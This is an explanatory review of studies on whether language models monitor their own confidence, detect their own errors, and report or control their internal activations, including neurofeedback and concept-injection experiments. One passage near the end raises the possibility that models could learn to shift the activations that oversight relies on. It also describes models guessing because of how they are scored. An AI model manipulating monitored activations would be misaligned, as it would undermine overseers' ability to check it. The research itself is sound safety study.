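In a first-order model of confidence, one signal drives both the choice and the confidence in it. For example, someone judging whether dots on a screen are drifting left or right might gather evidence for each direction, pick the direction with more evidence, and feel more confident the more the evidence favours it. In a second-order model, the person evaluates the choice using a partly separate signal. This signal can conflict with the one that drove the choice, so the person can notice a mistake without being told.

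The obvious first-order signal for a language model is the probability it assigns to its own answer. Suppose a model has to name the capital of Australia and always gives its most likely answer. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Answer | Probability when answering | Probability when evaluating |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Canberra | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Melbourne | 0.10 | 0.10 |

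The model answers "Sydney". If it can check this answer only against the first column, it has no basis for calling it a mistake, because Sydney still scores higher than every alternative and is more likely to be right than wrong by that measure. With a second signal, like the one in the last column, the model could reject Sydney and switch to Canberra.

The argument is weaker when the probability is spread over many answers. If Sydney had been the most likely answer with a probability of only 0.30, a first-order system could calculate that this answer was probably wrong, even though no other answer was more likely. So a model can flag its own answers as probable errors without having a second-order signal. To demonstrate such a signal, researchers also need to show that the model's evaluation contains information that the answer's probability lacks.

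### Answering or abstaining

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use confidence to decide when to abstain. They turned 1,000 difficult factual questions into four-option multiple-choice questions. One question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 and offers Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and "Golden Gate". They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, which all answered without writing out any reasoning.

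In phase 1 the models had to choose one of the four options, and GPT-4o was right 63.7% of the time. The researchers measured its confidence by the probability it gave to its chosen option. Raw probabilities tend to be too extreme, so the researchers first divided the logits by a constant that made confidence match accuracy as closely as possible on another 1,000 questions. For GPT-4o the constant was 4.1. If there were only two options and their logits differed by 4.1, this correction would lower the model's confidence from 98% to 73%. The corrected confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, was 0.90, compared with 0.5 for a useless score.

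Phase 2 added a fifth option, abstaining. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose to 69.1%. The researchers then fitted a formula to its choices:

chance of abstaining = σ(b₀ + b₁ × confidence + b₂ × difficulty)

Here σ converts any number into a probability, and the confidence comes from phase 1, before abstaining was possible. An extra 10 points of confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. Kumaran and colleagues estimate GPT-4o's implicit threshold, the confidence at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain, at about 77%. The coefficients they report for a version with confidence as the only predictor imply 56% (2.746 / 4.871), so the exact figure is doubtful.

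Confidence had about ten times as large an effect on whether GPT-4o abstained as any other factor tested, including the question's difficulty, its topic and how easily a Wikipedia search found relevant text. But confidence alone gave a pseudo-R² of only 0.11 (roughly, the share of the variation it explains), so most of the variation in abstention is still unexplained.

### Steering confidence

Phase 3 was an intervention on Gemma, whose activations are open to researchers:

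1. From questions that Gemma had answered correctly, the researchers chose 25 with a high confidence margin and 25 with a low one. The margin is the probability of the best real option minus the probability of abstaining.
2. They averaged the residual stream at the prompt's last token over each group and subtracted the low average from the high one.
3. They added this vector, or its opposite, at one layer while Gemma answered 500 other questions. Its length was between 1.5% and 6% of the stream's usual length.

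Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions. The strongest steering toward low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%, both averaged over layers 30 to 40.

The researchers used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect of steering on abstaining passed through confidence. They multiplied the effect of steering on confidence by the effect of confidence on abstaining, which gave −0.55, and divided this by the total effect of −0.82. By this estimate, 67% of the effect passed through confidence. Another 26% passed through the model's policy, meaning how readily it abstains at a given level of confidence.

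Steering clearly changes how often Gemma abstains, but the evidence that it does so by changing confidence is weaker. The margin used to build the vector includes the probability of abstaining, so the vector may simply make option 5, the option to abstain, more or less likely. The mediation analysis has the same flaw, because it measures confidence as the change in the best real option's probability minus the change in the probability of abstaining. Gemma always picks the most likely option, so it abstains whenever abstaining is more probable than every real option. The analysis therefore comes close to explaining the decision to abstain with a measure of that same decision. A better test would apply the same vector when abstaining is not an option and check whether the model's confidence in its answers still changes.

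### Instructed thresholds and spoken confidence

In phase 4, the researchers told the models to answer only if they were more than T% confident, and varied T from 0 to 100. The threshold alone predicted GPT-4o's abstentions with a pseudo-R² of 0.11, and adding its phase 1 confidence raised this to 0.24. The model was also far too cautious. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when

T = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

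At 80% confidence this gives a T of 46, while a model that followed the instruction exactly would keep answering until T reached 80.

None of this requires a second-order signal, since a model could abstain based only on its answer's probability. The evidence for such a signal comes from verbal confidence. In a separate run, the researchers showed each model the question and its own answer, and asked it to rate the answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings were worse than the corrected probabilities at separating right from wrong answers, and the two correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. Yet in all four models, the two measures together predicted abstention better than either did alone.

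Kumaran and colleagues consider this consistent with a second-order signal but not proof of one. A simpler explanation is that both measures are noisy readings of a single signal. Two imprecise thermometers in the same room would each improve a prediction of when the heating comes on, even though both measure the same temperature. In Gemma, the activity just before the answer predicted both measures, and neither measure added much information beyond that activity. The researchers interpret the activity as a richer representation with two partly separate components, but they didn't manipulate the components separately.

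### Checking an answer after giving it

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), much the same team looked for a second-order signal that arises after a model answers. They compare it to recognition memory, in which someone who can't recall a name may still recognise that a suggested name is wrong. Similarly, a model might retrieve the wrong fact but detect that the finished answer doesn't fit the question.

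The main experiment gave Gemma 3 27B 7,227 trivia questions in three steps. The model answered and rated its confidence. In a new prompt, it then saw the question and its answer and had to say whether the answer was correct, with "Y" or "N". Finally, it gave a second answer. The second-order account makes four predictions:

- The model can detect some of its errors.
- Its verbal confidence predicts its verdict (Y or N) better than the probability of its answer does.
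- Its internal activity predicts the verdict better than its verbal confidence does.
- That activity also predicts which errors it will manage to correct.

The researchers measured the activity at the line break right after the answer, where an earlier study by the group had found that models store a confidence signal. At that position the model has processed the question and the answer but not the request to check them, so the activity can't be a response to the request.

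Gemma accepted 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones, so it detected some errors but missed most of them. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first answer to 79.2% on the second. Among wrong answers, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens did not predict whether Gemma accepted the answer (AUROC 0.48), but verbal confidence did (0.74). However, average log-probability is an imperfect measure of first-order confidence. A model that is certain of a fact might still divide its probability between "NYC" and "New York City", so a better measure could narrow the gap between the two.

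For the other two predictions, the researchers trained linear probes on layer 30 activity. The table compares the probes' AUROC with that of the best combination of outward measures, such as verbal confidence and the answer's log-probability.

| Prediction | Cases | Outward measures | Activity at the line break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, all answers | 7,223 | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| Verdict, wrong answers | 1,764 | 0.715 | 0.958 |
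| Whether the model changes a wrong answer | 1,764 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Whether the changed answer is right | 856 | 0.475 | 0.614 |

Gemma's verdict is nearly determined before anyone asks for it. The probe predicts that verdict better than it predicts whether the answer is correct, as its score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the verdict and at only 0.46 with the answer's correctness.

The result for successful corrections is the most surprising, because nothing in the model's outward behaviour predicted them. It is also the weakest, since 0.614 is only a little above chance. The same test gave 0.68 in Qwen 2.5 7B. In Gemma, it gave 0.86 on a different task, which was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

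### What the causal tests add

The researchers then used 1,000 questions to test whether Gemma uses this activity. They measured error detection with d′, which is 0 if the model accepts right and wrong answers equally often and increases as it distinguishes them better. Replacing the answer's tokens with an average lowered d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the original activity at the line break alone, at layer 30, raised d′ to 0.89. Restoring it one or nine tokens after the line break had no effect at any layer, even though probes could also decode the verdict there. Restoring it at the prompt's last token, just before the model gives its verdict, brought d′ back completely, to 1.25 at layer 35.

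Disabling the line break alone did no harm, because the answer's last token carries the same information. At layer 27, d′ was 0.82 with only the last token disabled and 0.31 with both disabled. So the line break holds a usable copy of information that the verdict depends on. That information could be a finished evaluation, as the researchers believe, or just enough about the answer for later layers to evaluate it. The researchers didn't test correction causally, so the evidence that the signal helps the model fix its errors is correlational.

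### Difficulty as a rival explanation

Hard questions lower a model's confidence and give it more reason to abstain and to doubt its answers. A model could therefore produce many of these results just by recognising hard questions, as a teacher can often predict which exam questions a class will fail without seeing anyone's answers.

In the abstention study, Kumaran and colleagues estimated each question's difficulty from how often GPT-4o answered it correctly over 20 runs with the options shuffled. Once they included confidence, difficulty did little to improve predictions of GPT-4o's abstentions, though it still helped predict Gemma's. Their controls for topic and searchability are cruder, since the topic measure captured only 23% of the variation between questions and the search found nothing for 32% of the questions.

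Gemma's activity at the end of the question, before the options appeared, barely predicted either kind of confidence. The model was therefore probably not just responding to the question's wording, but it could still have been responding to how hard it was to choose between those particular options. Steering avoids this problem by comparing responses to the same question with and without the intervention, but it may have changed the model's preference for abstaining rather than its confidence.

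The error-detection study has a better control. Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma the same 1,929 questions with different answers, and counted how often it accepted a wrong one:

| Wrong answer | Accepted |
|---|---|
| The model's own | 59% |
| Plausible | 31% |
| On topic but clearly wrong | 11% |
| Unrelated | 2% |

The last three rows use the same questions, so question difficulty can't explain why the model accepted some wrong answers more readily than others. Something in the model must respond to how well an answer fits.

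Question difficulty may still explain part of how a model detects its own errors. Qwen kept more than half of its ability to detect errors when the researchers hid the answer (d′ fell from 1.44 to 0.83), probably because the question alone indicated how likely a mistake was. Gemma lost almost all of this ability without the answer.

Two of the study's other controls are weaker than they appear. Probes on the third token of each question predicted nothing, but the model has processed very little of the question by then. The researchers also trained a probe to predict how reliably Gemma knows the answer, based on 20 sampled answers per question. Its direction was almost perpendicular to that of the verdict probe, with a cosine similarity of 0.007, but two random directions in Gemma's 5,376-dimensional stream typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.014. The verdict probe's score still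 improved predictions of changed answers and successful corrections after the researchers accounted for this reliability, which is better evidence that the score reflects more than reliability.

The experiment with other answers also shows that Gemma can evaluate answers it did not produce. A probe trained on Gemma's own answers predicted Gemma's verdicts on clearly wrong answers from elsewhere with an AUROC of 0.84. In the checking step, Gemma also received its own answer only as text in a new prompt. The evaluation seems to be a judgement of a question and an answer, which the model could make about anyone's work, rather than a reading of the state it was in when it answered. It may well still be second-order in the sense that it differs from the process that produced the answer.

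The verbal ratings in this study are a better candidate for self-monitoring. Gemma gave them immediately after answering, when its attention could still reach the activity that had produced the answer. Researchers could test whether it uses that activity by having it rate the same answer twice, once after producing it and once after reading it in a new prompt, and checking whether the first rating is more accurate.

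### Having a signal and acting on it

A model can have a usable confidence signal and still fail to act on it. With the phase 4 instructions written for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. Another model wrote 20 paraphrases of the instructions, and 13 of them made Gemma abstain more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's confidence signal was available throughout, but whether it acted on the threshold depended on the wording. In the error-detection study, Gemma also changed 27% of the wrong answers it had declared correct.

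Newer models differ in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from October 2026, reports what the firm calls a hallucination rate. This is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of all those it answers wrongly, partially or not at all. The rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

The most accurate models do not always guess the least. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score, which rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, was 46, while Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable was wrong on about 22% of all questions and had a hallucination rate of about 69%. Carbon was right on about 59% and wrong on about 5%.

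Models guess partly because of how developers score them. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, an answer with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 points on average, so the model should answer only when p is above 0.5. If a wrong answer loses nothing, the model should always guess. When it launched the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that scoring without a penalty encourages models and the labs that train them to attempt every question. Training with such scoring could teach a model to ignore even a perfect confidence signal.

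Guessing can also fall quickly from one model to the next. In September 2026, on the previous version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. If Astra had declined more questions at random, it would have lost many right answers, so it probably has some signal of which answers to withhold. The hallucination rate can't show whether Astra's confidence signal is better than Sol's or whether Astra only acts on a similar signal more often, since a model that declined every question would score 0%.

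## Neurofeedback tests of reporting and controlling internal activity

Neurofeedback, a technique from neuroscience, lets researchers test a subject's access to almost any pattern of its internal activity they choose, not just signals with an obvious use to a model, such as confidence. They measure the activity, turn it into a score and show the score to the subject, who tries to change it.

### Neurofeedback in people

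Li and colleagues, who adapted neurofeedback for language models, give the example of reducing fear. A person in a scanner looks at frightening pictures of spiders, sees a score calculated from their brain activity, and tries to lower the score, perhaps by imagining lovelier spiders.

In decoded neurofeedback, the person doesn't know what the score measures. Researchers first train a classifier to recognise a pattern of activity across many voxels, such as the one that angry faces produce. In the procedure that *Current Status of Neurofeedback for Post-traumatic Stress Disorder* describes, people did 165 trials a day for three days. They spent six seconds of each 20-second trial trying to "somehow" regulate their brain activity. A few seconds later they saw a disc, which was larger the more closely their activity had matched the target pattern, and they earned money for success. According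 to *The DecNef collection, fMRI data from closed-loop decoded neurofeedback experiments*, hiding the target reduces the influence of what participants know about it.

Neurofeedback training can work even when people don't know how they do it. In *Multivoxel neurofeedback selectively modulates confidence without changing perceptual performance*, people learned to produce brain patterns linked to high or low confidence. Asked how they had enlarged the feedback disc, they mentioned strategies such as counting, focusing on the disc and thinking about food. Months later, nine of them tried to guess which group they had been in and did no better than chance. People can control brain activity without being able to report what it represents, so successful control doesn't by itself demonstrate accurate monitoring.

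### Turning a model's activations into labels

Li and colleagues tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 70 billion parameters. Their sentences came from ETHICS, a dataset of short first-person descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. The procedure had five steps:

1. They chose a direction w in the residual stream at one layer. One option was the direction that best separated moral from immoral sentences, which they found with logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. The others were principal components of the activity, numbered from the most variation to the least.
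2. For each sentence, they averaged the stream over all tokens to get a vector h and projected it onto the direction: a = w · h.
3. They gave the sentence the label 1 if a was above the median and 0 if it was not.
4. They showed the model up to 256 sentences with their labels. The prompt described the label as a score of "the activation of your brain".
5. They gave the model one of three tasks. In reporting, it predicted the label of a new sentence. In explicit control, it wrote a new sentence that should have a given label. In implicit control, the researchers supplied the sentence as the model's reply, so the model could only change how it processed that sentence.

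Here is an invented example with a two-dimensional stream and w = (0.6, 0.8).

| Sentence | Average activation | Projection | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 1 |
| B | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0 |
| C | (0, 2) | 1.6 | 1 |
| D | (−1, 1) | 0.2 | 0 |

The median projection is 1.1. A new sentence with activation (3, −1) has a projection of 1.0, so the correct answer in the reporting task is 0.

For the control tasks, Li and colleagues measured success with Cohen's d:

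d = (m₁ − m₀) / s

Here m₁ and m₀ are the average projections when the model tries to imitate label 1 and label 0, and s is the typical standard deviation within each group. Suppose three attempts at label 1 give 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8, and three attempts at label 0 give 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4. The averages are 1.4 and 1.0 and both standard deviations are 0.4, so d is 1. If the projections follow bell curves, a random attempt at label 1 will have a higher projection than a random attempt at label 0 about 76% of the time. If d is 0.25, this falls to 57%.

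### Which directions are easier

Llama 3.1 8B predicted labels more accurately as the number of examples increased. It did best with the morality direction, where accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off. Among the principal components, it did better with those that accounted for more of the variation.

Similarly, control was strongest for the morality direction and generally increased with model size. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote its own sentences, it could sometimes push its activity beyond the usual range. Control was much weaker when the researchers supplied the sentence, and close to zero in the early layers.

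Models reported their activations much less accurately than an ideal observer, a linear classifier with full access to the activations. Li and colleagues conclude that models can report only some of their internal activity. But a model has to work out from the examples which of thousands of directions determines the labels, so part of the shortfall may arise because the model fails to learn the rule, not because it lacks access to the activity.

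Li and colleagues call the set of directions that a model can report or control its "metacognitive space". To estimate how many dimensions a model can control, they divided a prompt's effect on its target direction by the prompt's average effect on all the principal components. In Llama 3.1 8B, this ratio averaged more than 1 for components 1 to 32 and less than 1 for components 128 to 512. They infer that the controllable space has between 32 and 128 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions. They compare this with a neuroscience finding that subjects learn to control a score more easily when it depends on patterns within the brain's usual range of joint activity. People and animals can also learn to control single neurons, but this typically takes hours or days, during which the connections in the brain can change.

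The estimate is rough because it depends on seven components and a conventional cut-off of 1. Prompts aimed at one of the early components usually moved that component less than prompts aimed at other directions did. This would be odd if the model had identified the target and was adjusting it, but less odd if the prompts were changing the general character of the sentences.

### Predicting the label from the text

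Suppose the examples label a sentence about helping a stranger as 1 and one about cheating in a test as 0. Anyone reading them could guess that the label tracks morality and predict the next one without seeing any activations. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) call this the trivial mechanism in *In-Context Neurofeedback*. The mechanism also explains explicit control, since a model that writes a kind sentence will have the activations that kind sentences produce. They extend the objection to implicit control, because a model may plan a moral sentence of its own, and traces of that plan may remain in its activations when the researchers substitute a different sentence.

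The objection is that the task doesn't require privileged access, a way of knowing one's own states that outside observers lack. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) makes such access the test of introspection, defining a system as introspecting if it learns about its internal states more reliably than a third party could with the same amount of computation or less. By this definition, someone who learns they have a fever by reading a thermometer isn't introspecting, because anyone else could read the same thermometer.

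Song and colleagues applied this test to sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. Four GPT and Gemini models wrote a sentence and then judged whether their own temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" when told to write a crazy sentence and "low" when told to write a factual one, regardless of the actual setting. They also judged their own temperature no more accurately than other models did. However, this test is hard because the software applies the temperature after the model has finished its computation, so the model could detect it only from the tokens, for example by comparing them with its own predictions.

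Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested the objection on Li and colleagues' task. They randomly shuffled the moral and immoral labels before training the classifier, so the direction it found in the activations no longer tracked morality. The models' accuracy on the resulting labels fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label.

For the principal components, Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the sentences' starting vectors, before any layer had processed them. With the same number of examples, these classifiers predicted the labels at least as well as the models did. The two results show that the original success doesn't require models to have access to their activations. They don't prove that models lack this access, since a direction without meaning may be hard to learn from a few hundred examples even for a system that can read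 it.

Singh and colleagues add that introspection requires a second-order process, such as one that represents an answer as a guess, as well as privileged access. Every computation in a model uses its activations. A model that judges whether a review is positive has to use its own representation of the review, but that would not normally count as introspection.

### Keeping the sentence fixed

Aoki and colleagues designed a version closer to the experiments with the disc. They told four models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families to maximise a score while replying with the same sentence every time. After each reply, a classifier used the model's activations to estimate how likely the sentence was to have a certain property, such as being positive, and the model received the estimate as a score from 0 to 100. In other sessions, the score rewarded the opposite property or was random. The models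 were not told what the score measured, and nobody could have worked it out from the conversation.

At the middle layer, the activations for neutral sentences became more positive over the 50 turns under two opposite rewards and under random scores. A model that controlled its activations should have moved them in opposite directions under the two rewards.

The team still found some differences between the opposite rewards. It ran 120 tests across three datasets, four models and five layers, measuring both the activations and the models' own judgements of the sentence. After correction for multiple tests, 45 were significant in the right direction. Of the 45, 24 involved sentiment and only 8 involved whether a statement was true. Qwen3-8B accounted for 19 of them and the larger Qwen3-32B for 6. All the effects were small (below 0.5). Telling the models that the score came from a classifier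 applied to their activations didn't help, and only 38 of 120 tests were significant in that case.

The full results also include reliable shifts in the wrong direction. In at least 11 of the 60 tests on activations, the one-sided p-value was above 0.99, so a test for the opposite effect would have given one below 0.01. The mix of shifts in the right and wrong directions suggests that the displayed numbers may affect the activations without any control by the model. For instance, a conversation full of high scores might make the representation of a neutral sentence more positive, which would help under one reward and hurt under the other.

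Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, tested the trivial mechanism directly, using 42 scores, most of which had no obvious connection with the text. One model wrote sentences, and the score came from the activations of either the same model or a different one as it read them. If access to its own activations helps a model, it should be able to move its own score further than an equally skilled model without that access can.

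After 20 turns, Gemma 4 31B had moved its own score by 24 points and Qwen3.5 27B by 11, on a scale where 98% of ordinary sentences fall within a 100-point range. But both moved other models' scores by similar amounts, and none of the five models tested did significantly better with its own score than with another model's. A model can therefore learn which sentences raise a score without access to the activations that produce it, even when a person would find it hard to guess how the sentences relate to the score.

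Baldelli and colleagues then kept the sentence the same and compared instructions to raise the score with instructions to lower it, using random scores as a control. Seven of the ten models showed no effect. In the other three, after 30 turns, the scores differed in the instructed direction by 1.8 points in Qwen3.5 27B, 1.1 in Qwen3.6 27B and 0.4 in Gemma 4 31B.

This is better evidence of control than the earlier results, because the models couldn't choose their words and most of the scores had no clear meaning. But the effects are tiny, and the team can't rule out that random scores affect a model differently under the two instructions. The team also doesn't claim that the models introspect. No one yet knows how a score in the text changes the activations for the next copy of the sentence.

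### Reporting the strength of a belief

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) asked whether models can report something more complex, the strength of two competing beliefs. They gave Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B questions containing a false suggestion, such as that New York is the capital of France, and let the models reason before answering.

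To measure a belief, the researchers took an activation from the model's reasoning and inserted it in place of "x" in the neutral prompt "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then mentioned Paris, for example, they counted that activation towards Paris. A belief's dominance is the share of layers and token positions whose activations count towards it. The measure picks up something that affects behaviour, since amplifying the belief that a model had not chosen shifted its preference between the answers in the intended direction in 67% to 85% of cases.

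They divided the dominance scores into low, middle and high, showed the models 30 labelled questions, and asked them to label new ones. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Singh and colleagues later trained classifiers to predict the same labels from the starting vectors of just two names, the subject of the question and the false answer ("France" and "New York").

| Belief | Model | Accuracy of the model | Accuracy of the classifier |
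|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | Llama | 46% | 50% |
| False answer | Llama | 54% | 55% |
| True answer | Gemma | 48% | 57% |
| False answer | Gemma | 42% | 50% |

The comparison shows that the names alone contain enough information to explain the models' accuracy. But the classifiers learned from up to 450 examples, so we can't conclude that the models used the same clues. On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, Gemma was right 39% to 43% of the time and Llama was close to chance.

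Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also ran an intervention that Li and colleagues did not. While the model read the question, they added an activation that encoded the false answer, without changing the text. The model's reports should not have changed if they depended only on the text. Gemma's "high" ratings for the false answer rose from 17% to 47%, and its "low" ratings for the true answer rose from 48% to 58%. Llama's "high" ratings for the false answer rose from 7% to 24%, and its "low" ratings for the true answer rose from 23% to 73%. In the pronoun task, the effect was less consistent in Gemma and absent in Llama.

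The reports therefore depend on activations, not just on the words. But adding an activation for New York may have much the same effect as mentioning New York more prominently in the question. The model could then give a higher label because the question seems more about New York, without representing how strongly it believes anything. Adding an equally strong activation for an unrelated city would help separate the two explanations.

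Another problem is that the labels described activity from an earlier run, in which the model reasoned its way to an answer. In the reporting task the model gave only a label, so that activity was no longer there to monitor, and the model could at best predict how it would have reasoned.

### Accurate reports that bypass the state

A model's report can be accurate without depending on the internal state it describes, which Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) call causal bypass in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*. They trained Llama 3.2 1B to report the activation of a single neuron, and its reports closely matched the neuron's natural activity. But when they replaced the activation with a different value, the reports often didn't track the new value, especially for neurons in late layers. The model had learned to estimate the activation from other signals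 that usually accompany it.

Including such replacements in the training fixed most of the problem. The ability still didn't transfer to neurons or layers left out of the training, which suggests that the model had learned a separate route for each one rather than a general way of inspecting itself. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the model is reading out a state directly, without the second-order representation that metacognition requires.

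They count a report as faithful only if it is accurate for natural activity and also follows an intervention. Li and colleagues tested only accuracy. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues tested both, but the names in the question could explain the accuracy, and the intervention added new content instead of changing only the strength of a belief. These studies show that models can learn to predict some facts about their own activations, but not that the models do so by monitoring those activations. Barez and colleagues similarly conclude in their wider review that models have privileged access for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but not universally or reliably.

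The evidence on control is slightly stronger. Models can change their activations considerably by choosing what to write, and a few can change them slightly when the words are fixed. Working out the target from a score is also much harder than following an instruction that names it, as Claude did when it kept citrus fruits in mind while copying a sentence. Even weak control is a reason to keep testing how much new models can influence the activations that oversight relies on. But a model that got much better at this might still be unable to report what it had changed, like the people who enlarged the disc while thinking about food.

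## Injecting concepts and asking the model what it notices

Neurosurgeons sometimes stimulate part of an awake patient's brain and ask what the patient notices. The equivalent for a model is what Anthropic calls concept injection. A researcher adds activity that represents a known concept, such as bread, and asks whether the model detects anything unusual. The J-lens swaps also change the model's activations, but here the researcher asks the model about the change itself.

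The prompt is the same whether or not the researcher injects anything, so the model can't work out the answer from the text, as it often could in the neurofeedback experiments. The researcher knows exactly what they added and can check the model's report against it.

### How an injection works

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested nine Claude models, the newest of which was Opus 4.1, from 2025. For each of 50 words, the procedure had four steps:

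1. He gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded the residual stream at one layer, just before the reply.
2. He subtracted the average for many other words, which leaves a vector v for what is particular to bread.
3. In a new conversation, he told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half the trials. He then asked whether it detected one and what it was about.
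4. On injection trials, he added the vector to the stream at the same layer, from just before the question to the end of the reply: new h = h + αv, where α is the strength.

Suppose the stream is (5, 2) for "bread" and averages (1, 3) for other words. The vector is the difference, (4, −1). Adding it at a strength of 2 changes a stream of (0, 6) to (8, 4).

Another model judged the replies. A reply counted as a success if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. The last condition excludes cases where the model detects the concept by reading its own output. For example, after one late-layer injection, the model denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence about its mental state, and only then reported an injected thought.

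Lindsey sets four criteria for introspection. A model's report must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, and that dependence must not come from the model reading its own output. The report must also come from an internal representation of the state itself, such as "a thought about bread", and not just from a tendency to say "bread". He acknowledges that his experiments don't show this fourth criterion directly. He treats the answer to the yes-or-no question as indirect evidence, since a tendency to say "bread" doesn't by itself lead the model to answer "yes".

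### What the Claude models reported

Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials with the best injection layer and strength. In Opus 4.1, the best layer was about two thirds of the way through the model. None of the released models gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection.

Weak injections usually had no effect on the reports, while strong ones took over the reply. One strong injection of "vegetables" produced the statement "fruits and vegetables are good for me". Sometimes the model denied detecting a concept that still affected its reply. Opus 4.1, for example, reported no injected thought but added that the ocean was calm. Random vectors worked much less well than concepts, needing about four times the usual strength to produce any reports and then producing them in only 9 of 100 trials.

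The results also depended on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but 2 of 50 replies seemed to reflect the injected concept.

In another test, he injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence. When he asked what word it was thinking about, the model often gave one related to the concept, and it could still repeat the sentence exactly when asked. All nine models did both more often than chance would predict, so the injection doesn't simply make a model misread the text.

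### Judging whether a word was intended

Users can write part of Claude's reply for it. Lindsey showed Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and wrote an unrelated answer for it, such as "bread". When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called the word an accident. If he had also injected the vector for "bread" while the model read the sentence, it more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Injecting a different word's vector had less effect, and injecting the "bread" vector after the forced answer did not have this effect.

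The model's judgement therefore depends partly on its activity before the answer, but that activity need not be an intention. The injection might make the sentence seem to be about bread, which would make "bread" a reasonable answer. The injection worked best just past the middle of the model. It did not work at the layer that had been best in the detection test, about two thirds of the way through, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

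Lindsey also tested whether models could control a thought, much as Gurnee and colleagues later did with citrus fruits. He told models to copy a sentence while thinking about something else, such as aquariums, and measured how closely their activations matched the aquarium vector. The match was stronger than when he told them not to think about aquariums, and promising a reward for thinking about them worked about as well as an instruction. In Opus 4.1, but not in the older Claude 3 models, the match disappeared by the last layer, so the thought had little chance to affect the output. Lindsey notes that such control may not require introspection.

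### Detecting a change without knowing its content

In Lindsey's main test, a model had to both detect and name the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, scored detection and naming separately. They used 821 concepts and two of the largest open models, and excluded incoherent replies when calculating the rates.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
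|---|---|---|
| Detection, best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Correct naming, best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms without injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Share of wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

(Zero false alarms in 30 trials is still compatible with a true rate of almost 10%.)

If a model detected an injection by recognising the concept, its wrong guesses should often be near misses. Instead, both models mostly guessed common, concrete, pleasant things, most often apples. The grader counted related words as correct, which weakens this argument because it removed most near misses from the wrong guesses. But naming rates were low even with this generous grading, and the injected concepts don't explain why one model guessed "apple" thousands of times.

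Three further experiments separated detection from naming:

- Lederman and Mahowald made the model acknowledge the instructions with the concept word, for example "Bread." instead of "Ok." With injection at layer 35, this raised Qwen's naming rate from 6.1% to 23.8%. The largest rise in detection at any layer was 11.4 percentage points. The word alone caused no false alarms.
- They stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply. Detection barely changed, but Qwen mentioned the concept much less often when the injection had been in the middle or late layers.
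- They measured when Qwen named a concept. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply. Correct ones came after about 15 words with injection at layer 20, and after about 43 words at layer 35.

They conclude that a model first detects something unusual and then produces a concept as it writes. The concept is a default such as "apple" unless the continuing injection pushes the model towards the right word. They compare this to a classic account of human introspection, in which people register that something has happened in their minds and then invent the details.

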